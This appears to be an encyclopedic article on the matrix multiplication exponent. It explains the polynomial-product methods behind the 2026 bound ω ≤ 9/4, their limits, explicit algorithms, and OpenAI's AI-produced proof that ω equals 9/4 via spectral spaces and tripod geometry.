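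1. Combine S with the tensor for multiplying two polynomials that have m coefficients each. A cell in block number ℓ now has an extra index i on the shared leg, an extra index j on the second leg and the index i + j − 1 on the third.
2. Scale the positions on the three legs by powers of a small number ε, with the exponents i², ℓ² + 2ℓ(j − 1) and −2ℓ(i + j − 1). For every cell these add up to (i − ℓ)².
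3. Let ε tend to 0. Only the cells with i = ℓ survive, so each block keeps its own part of the shared leg and the blocks no longer overlap. The index j remains free and links the other two legs, which makes it a wire with m values.

The result is m separate copies of T, each with its wire. The polynomial product in step 1 takes only 2m − 1 multiplications if we allow a vanishing error, so the whole construction uses fewer than 2m copies of S, or fewer than two per copy of T on average. Applying the same argument to a large Kronecker power of S loses a factor of 2 for the whole power, so the loss per copy of S tends to zero as the power grows.

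At a spectral point φ, the lemma becomes an inequality. Let p be the price of the wire between the two legs that the blocks do not share. If p is positive, then for any blocks T₁, …, T_m, including blocks of different kinds,

φ(S)^(1/p) ≥ φ(T₁)^(1/p) + … + φ(T_m)^(1/p).

For Strassen's tensor this gives the bound of 2.3212. In 2013 Cohn and Umans introduced a variant of ω in which the nonzero cells of the matrix multiplication tensor may hold any nonzero numbers, not just ones. Li also uses the lemma to settle a question about this variant by showing that it equals ω.

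### From polynomials to matrices

Lowering the exponent requires a tensor that takes few multiplications to compute and breaks into many wires. The second preprint used multiplication of polynomials with three coefficients, dropping all terms in X³ and higher from the product. The third used ordinary polynomial multiplication.

Multiplying polynomials with a and b coefficients gives one with a + b − 1 coefficients. The textbook method takes ab multiplications, but a + b − 1 are enough over a large enough field. The faster method evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point, and recovers the product's coefficients from the results. Evaluation and recovery use only weighted sums, which do not count toward the number of multiplications. For a₀ + a₁X and b₀ + b₁X, the three products a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) are enough, because subtracting the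 first two from the third gives the middle coefficient.

Poly(a, b) denotes the tensor of this problem. When a = 1, the problem is multiplying a list of b numbers by a single number, and the tensor is a wire with b values between the second input and the output. Matrix multiplication is a Kronecker product of three wires. The proof therefore starts with large polynomial products, which need few multiplications for their size, and breaks them down towards wires. It uses two relations between polynomial products, both of which leave the first polynomial, f, unchanged.

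The first relation moves one coefficient from one product to another. If we can compute fg and fh, where g and h have b coefficients each, then we can also compute fg + X·fh = f·(g + Xh), and g + Xh can be any polynomial with b + 1 coefficients. The pairs (g, h) with g + Xh = 0 are the pairs (−Xr, r), where r has b − 1 coefficients, and for these fh = fr. In the limit, two copies of Poly(a, b) give one copy of Poly(a, b + 1) and one of Poly(a, b − 1), all with the same f.

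The second relation gets three products from one. If g has 2b + a − 1 coefficients, we can place one polynomial in its lowest b coefficients and another in its highest b. Multiplying g by f then gives both products in separate parts of the output. The a − 1 coefficients in the middle of g must be zero. If we lengthen g by b coefficients, the middle has room for a third product with f, in which the second input and the output swap roles. So Poly(a, 3b + a − 1) yields three copies of Poly(a, b), one with two legs exchanged. For a = b = 3, 11 coefficients in g are enough.

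The exchanged legs complicate the accounting because the three wires can have different prices. Averaging over all six orders of the polynomial product's legs resolves this. In Li's version, let τ be the average of the three wire prices at a spectral point, and let v(a, b) be the geometric mean of the values of Poly(a, b) over the six orders, raised to the power 1/τ. Then v(a, 1) = a and v(a, b) = v(b, a). By the untwisting lemma, the first relation implies that v(a, b) is concave in b, so its increases never get larger as b grows. The second implies that v(a, 3b + a − 1) ≥ 3v(a, b).

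These facts determine how fast v must grow. Between b and 3b + a − 1 there are 2b + a − 1 steps, over which v(a, b) at least triples. The first step is at least as large as the average one, so

v(a, b + 1) ≥ v(a, b) · (1 + 2/(2b + a − 1)).

We get from Poly(n, n) to Poly(n + 1, n + 1) by adding one coefficient to each polynomial in turn. Each addition multiplies v by at least 1 + 2/(3n), so the two together multiply it by at least (1 + 1/n)^(4/3). Multiplying these factors up from n = 1 gives v(n, n) ≥ n^(4/3).

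In the other direction, Poly(n, n) can be computed with at most 2n − 1 multiplications, so its value at every spectral point is at most 2n − 1, and therefore v(n, n) ≤ (2n − 1)^(1/τ). Both inequalities can hold for all n only if 4/3 ≤ 1/τ, that is, τ ≤ 3/4. The three exponents then add up to at most 9/4 at every spectral point, so ω ≤ 9/4 by Strassen's duality theorem.

The two relations and the untwisting lemma can be combined in endless ways, with different lengths and at different stages, but duality makes a difficult search through these combinations unnecessary. In terms of tensors, the result concerns 18 polynomial products, three for each of the six orders of the legs. Their Kronecker product takes at most (2n − 1)^18 multiplications. For large powers, it is at least as useful as the tensor for multiplying matrices of size n⁸, which gives an upper bound of 18/8 = 9/4 on the exponent.

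The upper bound on the exponent approaches 9/4 slowly as the polynomials get longer. Amanov and colleagues give a formula for the bound for each n. The bound is below 2.74 for n = 2, below 2.65 for n = 3, about 2.34 for n = 1,000, and about 2.30 for n = 1,000,000.

### The constraint on the prices of wires

The argument uses two polynomials of equal length. Allowing unequal lengths gives more information about spectral points than the bound on ω alone. Number the legs 1, 2 and 3, and let p₁ be the price of the wire between legs 2 and 3, p₂ that of the wire between legs 1 and 3, and p₃ that of the wire between legs 1 and 2. Amanov and colleagues prove that at every spectral point, and for all numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ ≥ 0,

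4(p₁x₂x₃ + p₂x₁x₃ + p₃x₁x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

The numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ set the proportions between the lengths of the polynomials. Przemysław Uznański had published the same constraint in another form earlier in October, in a note that Li says an AI model wrote.

The inequality has a compact form in terms of matrices. Let P be the table of wire prices, with the price of the wire between legs i and j in row i and column j and zeros on the diagonal. Let J be the 3 by 3 matrix in which every entry is 1. Then J − 2P is

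| | Leg 1 | Leg 2 | Leg 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg 1 | 1 | 1 − 2p₃ | 1 − 2p₂ |
| Leg 2 | 1 − 2p₃ | 1 | 1 − 2p₁ |
| Leg 3 | 1 − 2p₂ | 1 − 2p₁ | 1 |

A matrix M with entries mᵢⱼ has a quadratic form, which turns a vector x into the sum of all the terms mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. For J this sum is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², and for 2P it is the left-hand side of the inequality. The constraint therefore says that the quadratic form of J − 2P is never negative on vectors without negative entries. For the vector (1, 1, 1) the form is the sum of all nine entries of the table, so

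9 − 4(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ≥ 0,

and the prices add up to at most 9/4.

Other vectors limit how unequal p₁, p₂ and p₃ can be. The vector (2, 1, 1) gives p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃ ≤ 4. If p₂ and p₃, the values for the two wires at leg 1, both equal their maximum of 1, then p₁ must be 0. The flattening rank with leg 1 as rows has exactly these values, so this old spectral point satisfies the constraint with equality. Such vectors also give upper bounds for multiplying rectangular matrices.

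The constraint allows p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 3/4, which sum to 9/4. With these values the inequality becomes 3(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², which holds for all real numbers. But in October nobody knew whether any spectral point had these values of p₁, p₂ and p₃.

### Other fields and explicit algorithms

Mathematicians extended the theorem beyond the complex numbers within days. The complex numbers have characteristic 0, meaning that no sum of ones equals 0. In a field of characteristic 2, such as the field with two elements, 1 + 1 = 0, so arguments that divide by 2 fail. On 7 October, one day after OpenAI's release, Sela Navot, Kunal Marwaha, and Amanov and colleagues each released a Lean proof that ω is at most 9/4 over every field. On 12 October, Houxi Lü released a paper that extends the separation of blocks sharing a leg, and with it the bound, to every characteristic.

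The paper by Amanov and colleagues, dated 22 October, gives a full written proof for every field. Over the complex numbers, the trade of coefficients between two products follows from the representation theory of 2 by 2 matrices with determinant 1. The decomposition behind that argument can fail in positive characteristic, so their proof uses the map from (g, h) to g + Xh. Li notes that, with some care, the bound holds even for algorithms that use only integer constants.

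The argument also works without spectral points. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a direct measure of how much matrix multiplication one can extract from a tensor. The measure allows auxiliary matrix multiplications as long as their contribution is divided out at the end. It satisfies the same inequalities for polynomial products and gives the same bound over every field.

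OpenAI's proof shows that algorithms with exponents close to 9/4 exist, but it does not construct one, because duality only guarantees that a suitable combination of the relations exists. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit recursive algorithm. Its main tool is a way to obtain more polynomial products than one multiplies. Suppose that we want the products of one polynomial A with each of P₁, …, P_{c+1}. Multiply A by the c differences Pⱼ − XPⱼ₊₁ instead. If we shift the j-th result by j − 1 places and add all the results up, everything cancels except

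AP₁ − X^c·AP_{c+1}.

For large c, the two terms occupy separate coefficients, so we can read off AP₁. The differences then give the other products one after another.

So far, c multiplications have given c + 1 products, but each difference has one more coefficient than the original polynomials, and this cancels the saving. The real gain comes from the gap between AP₁ and X^c·AP_{c+1}, where all coefficients are 0. Pass adds one coefficient of a further polynomial Q, scaled by a small ε, to each difference, which puts part of the product AQ into the gap. Now c multiplications give c + 2 results, and the differences are no longer than before. (The last result is only the middle part of AQ, which corresponds to the product with exchanged legs in OpenAI's second relation.)

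Repeating the step in several variables and with the legs in different roles turns it into a fixed block scheme like Strassen's, but far larger. For a given c, such schemes reach every exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.367 for c = 10, which is below the laser-method record, and about 2.261 for c = 100. It tends to 9/4 as c grows. The algorithm works with integers throughout, but its constant factors are too large for practical use. Pass calls it "galactic" for this reason.

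Amir Shpilka, who proved a lower bound of about 3n² over the two-element field in 2003, also published an explicit algorithm. According to Li, Pass and Shpilka both give bounds on how quickly the exponent approaches 9/4 as the matrices grow.

### Why this method stops at 9/4

Earlier limits on matrix multiplication methods did not explain why the new proof stopped at 9/4. One of the most general compares the number of multiplications needed to compute a tensor with the number of separate multiplications that can be recovered from it. If the ratio of the logarithms of these numbers is far from 1, the tensor cannot prove an exponent near 2. Li notes that this limit keeps the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors from proving an exponent below 2.168, even with the untwisting lemma. Poly(n, n) needs 2n − 1 multiplications, and n can be recovered from it, so the ratio tends to 1 as n grows. This limit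 therefore did not rule out using polynomial products to prove an exponent of 2.

Amanov and colleagues found the obstacle in the relations themselves. They wrote down everything the proof uses: the cost of polynomial products, the separation of blocks that share a leg, the two relations between polynomial products, and the standard rules for combining tensors. Then they constructed a function F that respects all of these rules. If the legs of a polynomial product, in any order, have x, y and z positions, and m is the smallest of these numbers, its value is

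F = ((3m − 1)/2)^(1/4) · ((x + y + z − m)/2)^(3/4).

A wire with n values has legs with 1, n and n positions, so its value is n^(3/4). Poly(n, n) has the value (3n − 1)/2, which is below the 2n − 1 multiplications it requires. The tensor for n by n matrices combines three wires and has the value n^(9/4), while r separate multiplications have the value r. No permitted step increases a tensor's value. So if permitted steps turn r multiplications into the product of two n by n matrices, r is at least n^(9/4). This holds for combinations of steps of any length and for limits of such combinations.

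The theorem restricts proofs that use these ingredients, but it is not a lower bound for all algorithms. F is defined only for polynomial products and what can be built from them, so it is not a spectral point. An algorithm may use an unlisted restriction that F might violate. The laser method's limit of 2.3078 also applied only to certain proofs, and OpenAI's proof went below it by using a different tensor and a new lemma.

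The function narrows the search for a better algorithm, because a new relation between polynomial products can help only if F violates it. Amanov and colleagues tested several further relations, including Strassen's result that n by n matrix multiplication yields about 3n²/4 separate multiplications, and F satisfied all of them. They did not know whether F agrees with some spectral point on the tensors where it is defined, but they wrote that ω would be exactly 9/4 if it does.

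## 24 November 2026: what the lower bound says and how it compares with earlier ones

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released "The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths", a 111-page paper whose main theorem is that ω = 9/4 over every field. The October algorithms had already given ω ≤ 9/4, so the new part is the lower bound, ω ≥ 9/4. The theorem applies to every arithmetic circuit, whereas the barrier that Amanov and colleagues found in October applied only to proofs built from a fixed list of relations between polynomial products. In the paper's words, which Maier quotes, the exponent exceeds that of the output size "by exactly one quarter".

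The theorem holds over every field, which matters because ω could differ between fields. As Li recalls, ω depends only on the field's characteristic, so the rational, real and complex numbers share one exponent. Fields in which 1 + 1 = 0 or 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 might have allowed faster methods, but the 9/4 lower bound applies to them too.

The paper also gives a bound for each size. For every n ≥ 2, a circuit that multiplies two n by n matrices has at least

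⌈n^(9/4)/2⌉

non-scalar gates, where the brackets mean rounding up. Additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants are free in this count. For n = 1,000 the bound is 2,811,707 gates. The formula contains no unspecified constant, and it holds for all n from 2 on, not only for sufficiently large n.

### What counts as an algorithm

The theorem holds for circuits with constants of any size and any number of layers, whereas Raz's result limited the size of the constants and Raz and Shpilka's limited the number of layers. It covers every method that uses only the four operations of arithmetic, including Strassen's method, the laser method, the polynomial methods of October and any method not yet discovered.

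Each output must equal the corresponding entry of the product as a polynomial in the 2n² inputs. Over the field with two elements, this is a stricter requirement than giving the right answer for every input. For example, x² and x are different polynomials but have the same value at 0 and at 1, so the theorem does not cover a circuit that works only because they agree there. The circuit must also work for all matrices. Fewer operations may be enough if most of the entries are known to be zero.

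The model also excludes algorithms that can read the digits of a number, and these can use surprisingly few multiplications. To multiply the row (3, 5) by the column (2, 4), write the row as 5003 and the column, in the opposite order, as 2004. Their product is 10,026,012, and the three middle digits, 026, give the answer 3 · 2 + 5 · 4 = 26. With longer numbers, one multiplication handles a row and a column of any length, so n² multiplications are enough for two n × n matrices of whole numbers. This does not contradict the theorem, because picking out the middle digits is not an arithmetic gate. The method is also not fast, because the numbers are at least n times as long as the original entries.

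The bound also does not limit running time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), stressed that the number of gates is different from the time a real chip takes, and that the result will not speed up existing graphics processors. Existing programs are also far above the bound. For n = 1,024, the bound is about 3 million non-scalar gates, while Strassen's method uses 282 million multiplications.

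### From the exponent to a bound for every size

The finite bound follows from ω = 9/4 in two steps. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not this bound (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026), so this section gives both steps in full.

The first step is a lower bound on rank, the smallest number of products needed to multiply two matrices of a given size. If a scheme multiplies n by n matrices with r products, using it recursively shows that ω ≤ logₙr, just as Strassen's seven products for 2 by 2 matrices gave log₂7. Since ω is 9/4, r must be at least n^(9/4). For example, 16^(9/4) is 512, so no scheme can multiply 16 by 16 matrices with 511 products, because its exponent would be slightly below 9/4.

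In terms of tensors, this is the fact that rank is at least asymptotic rank. Anand (2026), in *The Asymptotic Rank of the Five-Cycle Tensor*, writes the asymptotic rank of T as the greatest lower bound of the N-th roots of the ranks of its N-th powers, where N = 1 gives the rank of T itself. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors*, use OpenAI's result in the same finite form, for exact decompositions at every n ≥ 2. The bound n^(9/4) also holds for border rank, because border rank is also at least the asymptotic rank.

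The second step goes from products to gates, using a conversion due to Strassen. Take a circuit with L non-scalar gates, and choose values for the inputs at which no gate divides by zero. Around this point, each intermediate result a has a constant part a₀, a linear part a₁, a quadratic part a₂ and higher terms. The entries of a matrix product are quadratic, so the higher terms can be dropped. What remains of each gate is simple:

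- For a product ab, the quadratic part is a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀. Since a₀ and b₀ are constants, only a₁b₁ is a non-scalar multiplication.
- For a quotient c = a/b, the relation a = bc gives c₂ = (a₂ − b₁c₁ − b₂c₀)/b₀. Again there is only one non-scalar multiplication, b₁c₁.

Each non-scalar gate becomes one product of two weighted sums of the inputs. Because these sums may mix entries of x and y, the rank can be as high as 2L, so 2L ≥ n^(9/4).

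The conversion may fail over a finite field, where every choice of inputs might make some gate divide by zero. But a circuit over a finite field remains correct over any larger field, including infinite ones. The exponent is 9/4 there too, so the bound still holds.

Mixed sums can save real work. If the entries are numbers, then

(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₁x₂ + y₁y₂.

One multiplication gives two of the terms needed for an output. The other two terms, x₁x₂ and y₁y₂, each involve only one of the matrices, so the method computes them once per row of x and once per column of y and subtracts them wherever they appear. For even n, this reduces the n³ multiplications of the textbook method to n³/2 + n². The identity depends on x₂y₂ = y₂x₂, which is false for matrices in general, so it cannot be used recursively on blocks to lower the exponent.

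### Comparison with older bounds in numbers

The new bound for rank is n^(1/4) times n², while the best older bounds approach 3 times n². The two are equal at n = 81, where n^(1/4) = 3. For non-scalar gates, Bläser's bound has the leading term 5n²/2 over every field, and the new bound of n^(9/4)/2 equals that term at n = 625, where n^(1/4) = 5. The table compares these leading terms, with halves rounded up.

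| n | Rank, new: n^(9/4) | Rank, older: 3n² | Gates, new: n^(9/4)/2 | Gates, older: 5n²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 | 768 | 256 | 640 |
| 81 | 19,683 | 19,683 | 9,842 | 16,403 |
| 625 | 1,953,125 | 1,171,875 | 976,563 | 976,563 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 300 million | 500 million | 250 million |
| 100 million | 10¹⁸ | 3 · 10¹⁶ | 5 · 10¹⁷ | 2.5 · 10¹⁶ |

Comparing only leading terms makes the older bounds look stronger than they are, because each of them subtracts lower-order terms. The new bound first exceeds Bläser's 5n²/2 − 3n at n = 34 for rank and at n = 621 for gates. For border rank, it first exceeds Landsberg and Michałek's bound at n = 16, where the values are 512 and 507. Over the two-element field, Shpilka's bound for gates has a leading term of 3n², and the new bound does not exceed it until n = 1,296.

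The new bound is weak for small matrices. At n = 2 it gives 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.76, so at least five products, but the true minimum is seven. At n = 3 it gives at least 12 products, but Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are needed. The bound for gates is below the elementary bound of n² until n reaches 16.

The bound is weak at small sizes because it uses the asymptotic rank. One level of recursion with 2 by 2 blocks needs seven products, but methods that treat many levels together can bring the average factor per level as close to 4.76 as one likes. A lower bound of the form n^s that holds at every size cannot grow faster than that, so at n = 2 it can give at most about 4.76, which is below the seven products needed.

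An older bound of the form c · n² grows by a factor of only 4 each time n doubles. A large constant c can make it higher than the new bound at small n, but the ratio of the new bound to the older one grows by about 19 percent with each doubling of n, and it doubles whenever n grows sixteenfold. If each bound is written as a single power of n, the exponent for 3n² falls towards 2 as n grows, while the exponent for n^(9/4)/2 rises towards 9/4, from 2.15 at n = 1,000 to 2.20 at n = 1,000,000.

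For n above 4,096, the new bound for rank also exceeds 8n², which Efremenko and colleagues had proved is the limit for rank methods. With m = n² positions on each leg, that limit is 8m and the new bound is m^(9/8). A proof that ω is above 2 therefore had to use something other than the rank of a single matrix.

The theorem shows that at least n^(9/4) products are needed, and the October algorithms use at most n^(9/4 + ε) for any fixed ε > 0 once n is large enough. These bounds leave the exact number for large n undetermined. Because the definition of ω allows the extra factor of n^ε, ω = 9/4 does not by itself imply that some constant times n^(9/4) products are enough.

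### Where the paper came from

The paper names no individual authors and is "credited simply to 'OpenAI'" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). An internal OpenAI model, which the company has neither named nor released, produced the paper. It is in a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI keeps on GitHub, along with the October proof of ω ≤ 9/4.

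OpenAI had been using open research questions to test its models. According to 凤凰网, the model received about 4,000 questions during the evaluation, and each result chosen for the collection took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. With the nine manuscripts added on 24 November, the collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 families of related results. About 42 percent of the main results had formal proofs.

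OpenAI describes the collection as "raw research data" rather than finished academic papers. Its introductory file, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes, warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning does not apply to the exponent theorem, which has a Lean proof.

The other releases of 24 November included "Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum of tensors", a companion to the exponent paper. The companion work matters because proving a lower bound through Strassen's duality requires assigning compatible values to all tensors. Zhou credits the November manuscripts with constructing such values in Euclidean spaces and in CAT(0) spaces, where triangles are no fatter than flat triangles with the same side lengths. The written proof of the exponent theorem also relies on companion papers for a lower bound on networks that test lists for repeats.

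### The proof in outline

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin. Maier explains how the paper would use this algorithm to shrink networks for list distinctness, the seemingly unrelated problem of deciding whether all words in a list differ.

The networks are trivalent tensor networks, in which small tensors over bits, each touching at most three wires, together represent one large tensor. One way to build a network for list distinctness is to sort the list, which puts equal words next to each other. The proof needs a lower bound on the size of every network for this problem. The size per input bit must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the word length, even if one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. With the supposed algorithm, the networks could be compressed repeatedly until they were smaller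 than this bound allows.

Geometry connects the algorithm to the compression. The weight of a wire behaves like a distance between the two legs it joins. If the three legs of the matrix multiplication tensor are at the ends of a tripod, made of three segments of length 1 joined at one end, any two legs are at distance 2 and the three wires have a total weight of 6. Zhou reports that the common bit, the tensor in which all three legs share one two-valued index, has a weight of 8/3 on this tripod. A spectral point must give the common bit a weight of 1, so all weights are divided by 8/3. Each wire then has a weight of 3/4, and the three add up to 9/4. The October constraint had allowed these values without showing that any spectral point attained them.

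Most of the 111 pages turn this picture into an actual compression of networks. The construction uses "sphere tensors", along with sorting and table lookup inside the networks.

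## First part of the proof: prices of tensors as distances

The proof treats the prices of wires as distances between legs. They qualify as distances because two wires that meet at a leg can be joined into one.

Suppose one wire joins legs 1 and 2 and another joins legs 2 and 3. In their Kronecker product, leg 2 holds a pair of bits (a, b), leg 1 holds a copy of a, and leg 3 holds a copy of b. Now apply to leg 2 the linear map that sends a pair to 1 if a = b and to 0 otherwise. Leg 2 keeps only one position, and legs 1 and 3 hold the same bit, so they are the two ends of a wire. This wire is therefore a restriction of the product of the other two, and no spectral point can give it a larger value than that product. If d(i, j) is the price of the two-valued wire between legs i and j, taking logarithms gives

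d(1, 3) ≤ d(1, 2) + d(2, 3).

This is the triangle inequality. The map uses only the numbers 0 and 1, so the argument works over every field.

Anand shows that a wire with q values has price d(i, j) · log₂q, where d is the same distance as for two-valued wires. For q = 3, 3ᵏ lies between 2ᵃ and 2ᵃ⁺¹, where a is k · log₂3 rounded down. The price of k three-valued wires therefore lies between the prices of a and a + 1 two-valued wires. Dividing by k and letting k grow shows that a three-valued wire has log₂3 times the price of a two-valued wire.

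Every spectral point thus turns the legs of a tensor into points that are at most 1 apart. Two legs can share a point, in which case their distance is 0. For example, the flattening rank with the x leg as rows puts the y leg and the output leg at the same point, at distance 1 from the x leg.

### Spectral spaces

A spectral space extends these distances to prices for all tensors. It is a metric space whose points, or sites, can hold tensor legs, with a price for every tensor and every way of placing its legs on sites. In Zhou's formulation, the prices meet five conditions:

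- several legs at the same site count as one combined leg;
- adding or removing a leg with a single position does not change the price;
- renumbering the legs together with their sites does not change the price;
- a wire with q values between sites at distance d costs d · log₂q;
- on any finite set of two or more sites, the prices are those of a single spectral point, all multiplied by the same positive number.

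A nonzero tensor whose legs are all at one site costs nothing.

The number in the last condition is the price of the common bit that legs at all these sites share. At a spectral point this price is 1, so if the common bit costs δ on a set of sites, dividing all prices there by δ yields a spectral point. For three legs whose mutual distances add up to L, the three wire prices at this spectral point add up to L/δ, and therefore

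ω ≥ L/δ.

Doubling all lengths doubles both L and δ, so only the ratio matters.

The division is necessary because of the rule for sums. Take a spectral point for tensors with ten legs, and use it to price tensors that have more than one position only on legs 1, 2 and 3. These prices respect products and restrictions, but the common bit of the three legs may cost less than 1. Let G(T) be the value of such a tensor T before rescaling, and place two tensors U and V in separate blocks of a larger array. The N-th power of this array breaks into blocks made of j copies of U and N − j copies of V, and there are C(N, j) blocks of each kind. Having C(N, j) separate copies of a block is the same as combining one copy with a diagonal tensor of size C(N, j), which has the value C(N, j)^δ on these three legs. All blocks of one kind together have the value

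G(U)^j · G(V)^(N−j) · C(N, j)^δ.

These become the terms in the binomial expansion of (G(U)^(1/δ) + G(V)^(1/δ))^N when raised to the power 1/δ. There are only N + 1 kinds of block, so for large N the largest term determines the N-th root of the sum. In the limit, the values raised to the power 1/δ add up as the rule for sums requires. Raising a value to the power 1/δ divides its price by δ.

The price of a tensor also changes by at most d(x, y) · log₂q when a leg with q positions moves from site x to site y. The leg can be moved by contracting it with the x end of a wire that has q values and runs from x to y. The y end of the wire then replaces the leg. The wire costs d(x, y) · log₂q, so the move raises the price by at most this much. Moving the leg back along the same wire also raises the price by at most this much, so the original move cannot lower it by more.

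### Three legs at mutual distance 2

The proof places the three legs of the matrix multiplication tensor at distance 2 from one another, so the distances add up to 6. The lower bound on ω is 6/δ, where δ is the price of a common bit. A smaller δ therefore gives a stronger bound.

Two older results bound δ from above and below. Strassen proved that large powers of the tensor for 2 by 2 matrices yield nearly four separate multiplications per copy. At every spectral point, the tensor's price is therefore at least that of two common bits, so 6 ≥ 2δ and δ ≤ 3. The October constraint on J − 2P becomes a constraint on δJ − 2P when the common bit has price δ. For the vector (1, 1, 1), it gives 9δ − 4 · 6 ≥ 0, so δ ≥ 8/3. With three legs at these distances, the bound 6/δ therefore lies between 2 and 9/4.

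One way to realise the distances is a flat triangle. OpenAI's companion paper proves that every Euclidean space of finite dimension, with its ordinary distances, is a spectral space over every field. In such a space the common bit has a price with a direct geometric meaning:

1. Choose a random vector g whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers.
2. Take the inner product of g with each site, and record the range, which is the largest of these numbers minus the smallest.
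3. Average the range over all choices of g and multiply the result by √(π/2).

For two sites at distance d, the range is d times the absolute value of a standard Gaussian number, whose average is √(2/π). The price is therefore d, as it must be for a wire.

Suppose three sites have inner products a ≤ b ≤ c with g. The pairwise differences b − a, c − b and c − a add up to 2(c − a), so the range c − a is half their sum. Averaging turns each difference into a distance, so the price of the common bit is half the perimeter of the triangle. If the sides have length 2, the price is 3 and the exponent is 6/3 = 2.

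The same calculation gives 2 for a flat triangle of any shape. Adding dimensions does not change this, since three points always lie in a plane. Euclidean spaces therefore supply new spectral points but give no lower bound on ω above 2.

The tripod with arms of length 1 has the same three distances, since the path from one leg to another runs through the centre. Its common bit costs 8/3 in the spectral space that OpenAI's exponent paper uses, so the exponent is

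6/(8/3) = 9/4.

A price of 8/3 is the lowest that the October constraint allows. The new result is that a tripod with exactly this price exists.

If all three legs of the common bit are at the centre, its price is 0. Each leg has two positions, so moving it out to its tip adds at most 1 to the price. The price of the common bit is therefore at most 3, which is the price of three separate wires from the centre. The proof has to show that the price of a common bit can be 1/3 less than that of the three wires.

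By the same argument, any tensor whose legs each have m positions has a price of at most 3 · log₂m on the tripod. For multiplying q by q matrices, m is q², and the tensor's price is 6 · log₂q = 3 · log₂m, which is the maximum. So at a spectral point of this shape, no tensor with legs of the same size has a higher price than matrix multiplication.

### Why the older spectral points gave only 2

Before November 2026, mathematicians knew two families of spectral points beyond the flattening ranks. Strassen constructed the support functionals, which apply to a class of tensors that includes matrix multiplication. Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam constructed the quantum functionals, a continuous family for all tensors over the complex numbers, as Vrana and Zuiddam recount.

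Both families measure the legs of a tensor one at a time. Choose weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ that are not negative and add up to 1. Leaving aside how the two constructions choose coordinates, the price has the form

θ₁H₁ + θ₂H₂ + θ₃H₃,

where Hᵢ is the entropy of leg i, roughly the average number of bits that it takes to record a position on that leg. The entropy of a leg with m positions is at most log₂m. In the tensor for 2 by 2 matrices every leg has four positions, so each entropy is at most 2, and so is their weighted average. No choice of weights can give a price above 2.

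Adding the prices of the individual wires gives the same total. A two-valued wire between legs i and j has entropy 1 on those two legs and 0 on the remaining leg, so it has price θᵢ + θⱼ. Each weight appears in the prices of two of the three wires, so the prices sum to 2(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) = 2.

In October, Amanov and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether the explicit constructions gave every spectral point. Zhou had directed two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for a new spectral point that would prove ω > 2, but they had not found one by the time OpenAI released its manuscripts.

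### Spaces with thin triangles

The new spectral points rest on theorems about the space around an arbitrary spectral point. The first concerns CAT(0) spaces, where triangles are no fatter than flat ones with the same sides. For a triangle with corners a, b and c, let m be the midpoint of the side from a to b. The condition implies

d(c, m)² ≤ ½d(c, a)² + ½d(c, b)² − ¼d(a, b)².

A flat triangle satisfies this with equality. If all sides have length 2, the right-hand side is 3, so c is at most √3 ≈ 1.73 from the midpoint of the opposite side. On the tripod, this midpoint is the centre, and the distance is 1. Tripods are the thinnest possible triangles for given side lengths.

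The companion paper proves that every spectral space fits into a complete CAT(0) spectral space (one with no missing limit points) with all its distances and prices unchanged. The theorem covers every spectral point, because a point's legs and their distances form a small spectral space. Anand stresses this generality because upper bounds on asymptotic rank depend on it.

For three legs, the CAT(0) condition does not restrict the distances beyond the triangle inequality, because any three distances that satisfy the inequality fit a flat triangle. For four legs, it excludes some tables of distances that satisfy the inequality. Suppose neighbouring corners of a four-sided figure are at distance 1 and opposite corners are at distance 2. Each corner would then be the midpoint of a shortest path between its two neighbours. Opposite corners have the same neighbours, and shortest paths in a CAT(0)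 space are unique, so opposite corners would coincide, which contradicts their distance of 2.

The more useful part of the theorem for matrix multiplication is that, in the larger space, the price of any tensor is a convex function of the positions of its legs. This means that if all the legs move along shortest paths at constant speeds, the price halfway is at most the average of the prices at the start and the end.

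Adding a leg that holds another copy of a common bit does not change the price if the leg lies in the convex hull of the sites that already hold the bit. The hull is the smallest closed region that contains those sites and all shortest paths between its points. If the new leg is at one of the old sites, the price stays the same because a linear map at that site can copy the bit. The price is convex in the position of the new leg, so it cannot rise anywhere else in the hull. It cannot fall either, because deleting the new leg is a restriction.

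On the tripod, this determines the price of every step except the last. The bit starts at the centre. Copying it to the first tip has price 1, the price of a wire of length 1. Copying it to the second tip brings the total to 2, the price of the wire between the two tips, because the centre lies on the path between them. Another theorem from the companion paper implies that the price of copying the bit to a new site never rises when more sites already hold it, so the third tip adds at most 1. For the tripod with exponent 9/4, it adds 2/3.

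According to Zhou, the exponent paper also proves that, in the space around a given spectral point, the prices at a set of sites determine the prices everywhere in their convex hull.

### Adding legs to a spectral point

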